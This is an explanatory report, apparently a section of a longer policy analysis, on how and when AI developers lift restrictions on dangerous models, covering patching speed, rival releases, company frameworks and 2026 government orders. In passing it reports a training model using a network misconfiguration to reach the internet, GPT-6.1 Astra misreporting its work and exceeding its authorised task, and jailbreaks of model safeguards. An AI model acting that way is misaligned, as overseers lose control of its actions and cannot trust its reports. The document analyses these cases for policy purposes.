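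### How quickly have defenders used their access?

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, is the clearest success so far. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes a Mozilla post saying that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. The increase may overstate the difference between the models, since the team had also been learning to work this way since February.

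Firefox 150 came out in April, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a skilled team with early access can find and fix hundreds of flaws in less than three months. This is much faster than the one step a week that Landolt and colleagues allow.

According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. A well-funded attacker could therefore have found some of them without the model, and may already have done so. Mythos Preview would have made the search far easier for other attackers, so it was useful that Mozilla got to search first. We don't know how many attacks the fixes prevented, because nobody knows which of the 271 flaws an attacker would have found and used.

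Mozilla also has advantages that many defenders lack. It maintains its own code, has staff who can check and fix what the model finds, and sends updates straight to its users. FinBox Research describes open-source maintainers who had fixed only 75 of 530 serious bugs that one source reported to them. Some maintainers asked for fewer reports because they couldn't design patches fast enough. Even when a bank has a fix ready, it may have to wait for internal approval and the next maintenance period.

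*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats flaws as a queue for limited patching capacity, in which each flaw attracts attackers until somebody fixes it. Suppose a model finds 50 flaws a week and the maintainers can patch 10. After 12 weeks, they will have patched 120 and will have 480 waiting. With a better model that finds 100 a week, they will still have patched only 120. The paper concludes that defenders need to speed up both finding and patching, because the expected number of attacks grows without limit if attackers outpace either one.

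A developer running a defender-first window might therefore get more protection by paying engineers to write and test patches than by extending the window by a month. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that sorts AI-assisted vulnerability findings and passes them to the government and operators of critical infrastructure. The announcement included no figures on how quickly the flaws are then fixed, which are needed to estimate μ.

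### How long until attackers have a substitute?

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to track. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, estimated in 2026 that they trail the best closed models by about four months. Commey cites July 2026 tests in which the UK AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. These two estimates are why the table of head-start chances includes its last two rows.

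The gap is the time between the releases of two models with similar test results. How long a particular attacker waits can be quite different, and some will wait longer. For example, Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. An attacker also needs the right skills and software, and a model that matches another at finding flaws may be much worse at breaking into a network on its own.

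Some people won't have to wait for an open model. CSIS's *Who Pays?* mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos. People could also use a competitor's hosted model. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in its hacking tests, and the institute's experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours.

How much a substitute costs to use matters as well as when it is released. At advertised prices, one long run of a simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker might use a model that is six months behind if it can make 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus. These figures leave out the attacker's labour and differences in success rates, so they aren't the cost of a successful attack.

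Even if four months were the right average, the result would depend on how much the wait varies. The formula assumes it varies widely, with 39% of attackers having a substitute within 60 days. If every attacker waited exactly four months, a 60-day window would give defenders a head start 34% of the time instead of 27%, and a 168-day window 57% instead of 42%. The last 46 days of the longer window would then add nothing, because every attacker would already have a substitute.

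## Should a restriction end on a date or on a passed test, and who decides?

AI companies usually promise to loosen a restriction once the model is safe enough, and few say when that will be. Customers would find a date easier to plan around, but the restriction would then end regardless of what testers find. Often neither a date nor a test result decides when a restriction ends, because a rival releases a similar model first or a government intervenes.

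*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists options for when to release research on faked voices, faces and text, and the same options exist for any model. A developer can release a model immediately or on a date set in advance, as is common in computer security. It can also hold the model back and reassess the risk at regular intervals, for example every two months, or wait for an outside event, such as somebody else reproducing the work. The paper also lists staged release, but each stage still needs its own rule for when it begins, which can be a fixed timetable or an outside event.

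### Dates, tests and regular reviews

An end date mostly helps people outside the company. A laboratory that knows when a block on biology questions will end can plan its work around that date. A date also pressures the company to finish its repairs, as Project Zero's 90-day deadline does for software vendors. But repairs take an unpredictable amount of time, so a date set in advance will usually be too early or too late.

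Suppose a developer restricts a model while it builds a better filter. The work takes 60 days on average, with the same chance of finishing each day until it is done. If the developer has promised to lift the restriction on day 60, there is a 37% chance that the filter won't be ready. To cut this to 5%, the developer would have to promise day 180. But half the time the filter would be ready by day 42, and users would then wait at least another 138 days for no reason.

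A developer that waits for a passed test avoids both mistakes if the test is good, but it may be tempted to weaken the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, and may make it stricter, but a company that loses sales while a restriction lasts has a motive to loosen the threshold.

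A test can also be impossible to pass. If a developer demands proof that a model fails less than once in a billion conversations, no affordable trial will provide it, and the temporary restriction becomes permanent without anyone openly choosing that. ChatGPT users faced a different version of this problem with adult mode, because OpenAI never said what result would let the feature go ahead.

Regular reviews are a compromise. In the filter example, a developer that checks every 60 days would lift the restriction on day 95 on average, 35 days after the filter was ready. Checking every two weeks would shorten that delay to about seven days. But each check is another chance to approve a bad filter. Suppose the filter never becomes good enough and each review wrongly passes it 5% of the time. The chance of approving it within a year would be 26% with six reviews and 74% with 26 reviews. These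 figures assume the mistakes are independent, so repeating an identical test would add less risk. A developer that reviews often should therefore set a stricter pass mark or require two passes in a row.

Reviewers also have to look at more than past misuse, because a review that counts only incidents may find nothing until it is too late to act. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that malicious people must first learn about a capability, then turn it into a working tool and find that it is profitable. A capability that nobody has misused could be at any point on this path. Their example is Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video, which had existed for three years without anyone making it into an easy-to-use product. Once a tool is easy to use and has proved profitable, it is very hard to take away, an effect they call the access ratchet.

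### When a rival releases first

A competitor's release of an equally dangerous model is a good reason to loosen a restriction, because attackers can use that model instead. OpenAI was in roughly this position in August 2019, after students replicated GPT-2.

Under this rule, the least careful developer decides for everyone. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe to release. If each relies only on its own judgement, each model has a 10% chance of being released by mistake. If all five release as soon as one does, that chance rises to 41% for every model. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a related "defector problem", in which some groups gain an advantage by ignoring an agreement to hold back.

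A rival's release justifies loosening only the restrictions that it makes pointless. If the rival's model is good at hacking, that is no reason to lift a restriction on biology. And a model that only large companies can use doesn't give individuals much of an alternative.

Anthropic accepted a version of the argument in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules about catastrophic risks. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company said it would not stop developing a model it had classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Two years earlier, it had said it would delay development that might be dangerous. Anthropic attributed the change to the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

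The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions, and that breaking it would make future coordination between companies and governments harder. He also sarcastically quoted the logic of "they started it". Anthropic replied that one company holding back on principle doesn't make the world safer if its competitors carry on. That may be true of a single release, but such a promise is also valuable because competitors can point to it when they consider holding back themselves.

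A narrower clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI still decides whether it has met these conditions.

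### Combining the rules

A developer can reduce most of these weaknesses by combining the rules. It could keep the restriction for a minimum period, then require a passed test before relaxing it, and decide in advance what would make it restore the restriction. The minimum period prevents the developer from rushing the tests through in a few days before a launch. Since the model must also pass the test, the end of the period doesn't force the developer to release an unsafe model.

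Anthropic's postponement of its next training run combines a date with a test. It lasts at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Dario Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The test is the weak part of this rule because outsiders can't measure whether Anthropic is satisfied. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, though the other reports of Amodei's essay describe only the training delay.

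A deadline can also apply to safety work rather than to the restriction itself. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and a report comparing the two sets of findings would determine whether Anthropic had met the goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September. Missing the deadline would not have made anything less safe. Such a schedule gives customers waiting for a looser filter some information, although Anthropic assessed its own results.

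A plan to restore a restriction is useful only if the developer can act quickly. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. This system covers internal research, but a developer that raises a limit for the public needs something similar.

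The developer also has to decide what happens if the review date arrives and nobody has run the test. If the restriction lapses automatically, a slow testing team can cause an unsafe release. If it continues automatically, nobody has much reason to hurry. Letting the restriction lapse is reasonable for a turn limit, which the developer can restore within minutes, but it would be reckless for open weights, which can't be recalled once they are released.

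### What the companies' frameworks require

OpenAI's rules set conditions but no time periods. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. Read literally, these rules also cover loosening, because OpenAI could remove a safeguard only if the remaining ones still sufficiently minimized the risk, and most of the difficulty is in judging what is sufficient.

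OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the framework dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. Many research projects had to stop until they met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said this would take "as long as it takes to get there." Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, which quotes her, gives no date for any project to resume, so the restriction depends almost entirely on passing a test.

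By November, OpenAI had divided a model's life into the stages of research in isolated systems, use by employees, and release to outsiders. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and admits that the requirements slow releases. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The document doesn't make clear which decisions must go to either body.

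Anthropic relies more on regular reporting. Under the February policy, it publishes a report on its overall risks every three to six months, which is close to Ovadya and Whittlestone's periodic evaluation. In his second post on the policy, thezvi counts these reports among the few promises that matter, along with the company's published safety plans and the power of its chief executive, board and others to veto big advances in capability. He concludes that the policy is a plan without real commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. The Indian Express reports that outside reviewers without major conflicts of interest will examine the risk reports. That would help, provided the reviewers see any change to the policy before it takes effect.

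Google updated its framework in September 2026 and now tracks levels below its red lines for some dangers, including weapons and misalignment, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). These levels give Google an earlier warning, so it has more time to prepare safeguards. Users can't tell from such a warning when a restriction will end, nor could they tell from Google's launch of Gemini 4 Argon a week later.

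### GPT-6.1 Astra misses its date

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but said on 28 September that it would not release the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back.

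Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" (giving up when a task gets difficult). GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

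A model that abandons every hard task will hardly ever exceed its authority, so a developer could pass a test that checks only whether the model stays within its authority by making the model less useful. To avoid this, the developer also has to set a minimum for usefulness and require the model to meet both standards at once.

The decision shows that a test can override a date even when a company has strong commercial reasons to keep to the date. OpenAI was about to hold its developer conference, where it had launched products before. But the company didn't publish the standard for passing, so nobody outside can tell how far the model fell short or whether the next model will have to meet the same standard. On 18 November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back. Affected users still have GPT-6 Astra, so they lose only the improvement.

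### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, announced conditions for doing so. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that when the company released its v3.2 model a year earlier, the documentation did not mention safety tests. Such omissions were common in China. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

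The new policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek places each model on one of three levels in each area. Inc. Russia describes them as follows:

| Level | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open models | The standard checks |
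| L2 | At least equal to the best open models, but behind the best closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly with staged publication |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Proof of a sufficient safety margin |

If DeepSeek can't show the margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. It judges access through its website and API separately, so it could offer a model online without releasing the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test models intended for download with its online protections switched off. This is sensible because those protections stay on DeepSeek's servers and aren't included in the download.

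The rule about rivals is part of the classification, because the levels depend on other companies' models. A model that matches the best closed systems in December is L3. If American companies release much stronger systems in March, the same model would be only L2, although nobody had made it safer. If DeepSeek reclassifies models in this way, an L3 model might wait only a few months. This makes some sense, since a model's release adds less danger when attackers have better alternatives. But most of those alternatives would be hosted models with filters and account monitoring, and DeepSeek's would have neither. A biological weapon made with the older model's help would also be just as deadly, even if a newer model could have helped to make it.

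DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, and an internal document is enough to establish the safety margin. It has not withheld any model so far, but checking before publication is a clear improvement on 2025.

### The official periods and their force

The time periods in official texts are for testing before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says, in an appendix passage quoted by miclchen, that "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially new systems. Most published testing windows have been much shorter, as the earlier table showed.

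The US executive order of June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The European period of 20 business days is nearly as long, at about 28 calendar days, but it is a minimum, while the American period is a maximum. A developer could satisfy both by having the testers work at the same time, but not one after the other.

None of these periods is a strict legal requirement. Signing the EU code is optional, though it is one way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. AEF-1 is voluntary. The executive order also described participation as voluntary, and the government was still working out the process when it restricted that summer's releases.

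In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews of up to 30 days and might later make them mandatory. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that the tests would cover open and closed models from any country and that the body would update them every quarter. Start-ups and universities whose models weren't at the frontier would be exempt.

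On 30 November, Amodei asked for a federal law, arguing that voluntary measures by individual companies are insufficient, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban a release that was too dangerous. Amodei also announced a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. He suggested that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

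| Rule | Period | What happens in that time | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days | Most model evaluations | Voluntary code, under a binding law |
| AEF-1 | At least 20 business days for substantially new systems | Outside evaluation | Voluntary |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Government vetting before release | Voluntary |
| Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Up to 30 days | Review by a standards body | Voluntary at first |
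| Anthropic's trial, November 2026 | 14 days | Waiting before the model helps develop its successors | The company's own rule |
| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | 60 to 90 days at first | The same kind of wait | Would need a law |

The last two rows cover restrictions on use inside the company, which the public never sees. Sixty days would be longer than any outside testing window in the earlier table, so a law like this could finally give testers enough time. It would also have to give them access to the model, because a wait without testing would achieve very little.

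### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government imposed the strongest restriction of 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic said this forced it to take both offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The workaround let the model find software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them, according to Anthropic's account in AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Officials had been worried since Anthropic warned earlier in the year that Mythos was good at finding flaws that hackers could use against critical networks.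 If the public could get around Fable 5's safeguards, it would have more or less the model that Anthropic had been withholding.

The investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and basically announced that he had created a cyber weapon. Sacks added that there was some truth in this. A company that gives such a warning should expect the government to take a jailbreak seriously.

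Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former head of security at Facebook, thought the government was wrong. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already pose. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis, and that the order was about the dumbest thing the government could do if it wanted to beat China. The Associated Press reported his remarks in O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

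Stamos's argument is that the order prevented almost no harm if attackers could do the same things with another model. Meanwhile, legitimate users lost Fable 5 for 18 days. But he was judging what Amazon's researchers had shown, and the government could reasonably worry about what a more determined attacker would do with the same technique. The two sides could have settled this by testing the unlocked Fable 5 and the best public models on the same hacking tasks. If Fable 5 did no better, the order should have ended immediately.

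Meanwhile, Anthropic built its new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work had "yielded significant progress", and the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Four days later, the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

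It made sense for the more dangerous model, Mythos 5, to come back first, because the government knew who would be using it, whereas Fable 5 was going back to the public and depended entirely on its filters. The order of events also fits a rule that ends a restriction after a successful repair. But there was no published standard for the repair, so other developers couldn't learn from the episode what they would have to fix in the same situation.

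### Thirteen days of approved customers

On the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the government. Two days earlier, Sam Altman had spoken to Lutnick about the release. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government process to become the long-term default and expected broader availability "in the coming weeks". It released the model publicly on 9 July.

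OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's risk threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model could find flaws and build parts of an exploit in OpenAI's tests, but couldn't complete an attack on its own. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found the model only slightly better than GPT-5.5 at hacking. The model discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software but struggled with well-defended targets.

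The argument for a preview was that these tests might have missed something. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks when people combined it with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. The government had another reason, because it had just seen one company's safeguards fail within three days of a launch. During the preview, OpenAI tested and refined its safeguards, and warned customers that the safeguards might block or delay some legitimate requests.

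The reason the preview ended is much less clear than the reason the Fable 5 order ended. There was no known jailbreak to fix, and OpenAI had said the preview would last weeks without tying its end to a result. Thirteen days of use by 20 vetted customers could show little about misuse. GPT-5.6 Sol was restricted after it had met OpenAI's standard, so the company had nothing specific to improve. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed a standard, which gave the company a specific problem to fix.

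Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI had agreed to the restriction, but the government had effectively banned its main rival's models two weeks earlier, which made the request hard to refuse.

### Who should decide?

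The developer knows the model best and can act fastest, and OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes restrain itself. But the developer loses sales by waiting, while other people bear most of the harm if it relaxes a restriction too soon. A company that sets its own pass mark can also lower it when a rival gets ahead.

A government can bind every company at once, which largely solves the problem of companies following the least careful one. It can also consider victims who aren't any company's customers. But in June, people had reason to doubt the US government's motives. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic was suing. Even a well-founded order looks like retaliation in that setting. A standard published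 in advance would have protected the government's credibility as much as Anthropic's business.

Independent testers have less to gain from either answer. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested in 2019 that external organisations might manage standard release practices, so that a few laboratories wouldn't control the development of AI. OpenAI has since taken a step in this direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before the model was deployed. Testers can measure how long a safeguard holds, but they can't determine from that how much harm is acceptable in exchange for a useful product. Somebody with public authority has to set that limit, preferably before anyone knows which company's model will exceed it.

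It makes sense to let many people tighten or restore a restriction, but to require an independent test and a second signature before anyone lifts one. If an employee stops a model by mistake, users lose access for a few hours, whereas mistakenly lifting a biology block could do much more harm.
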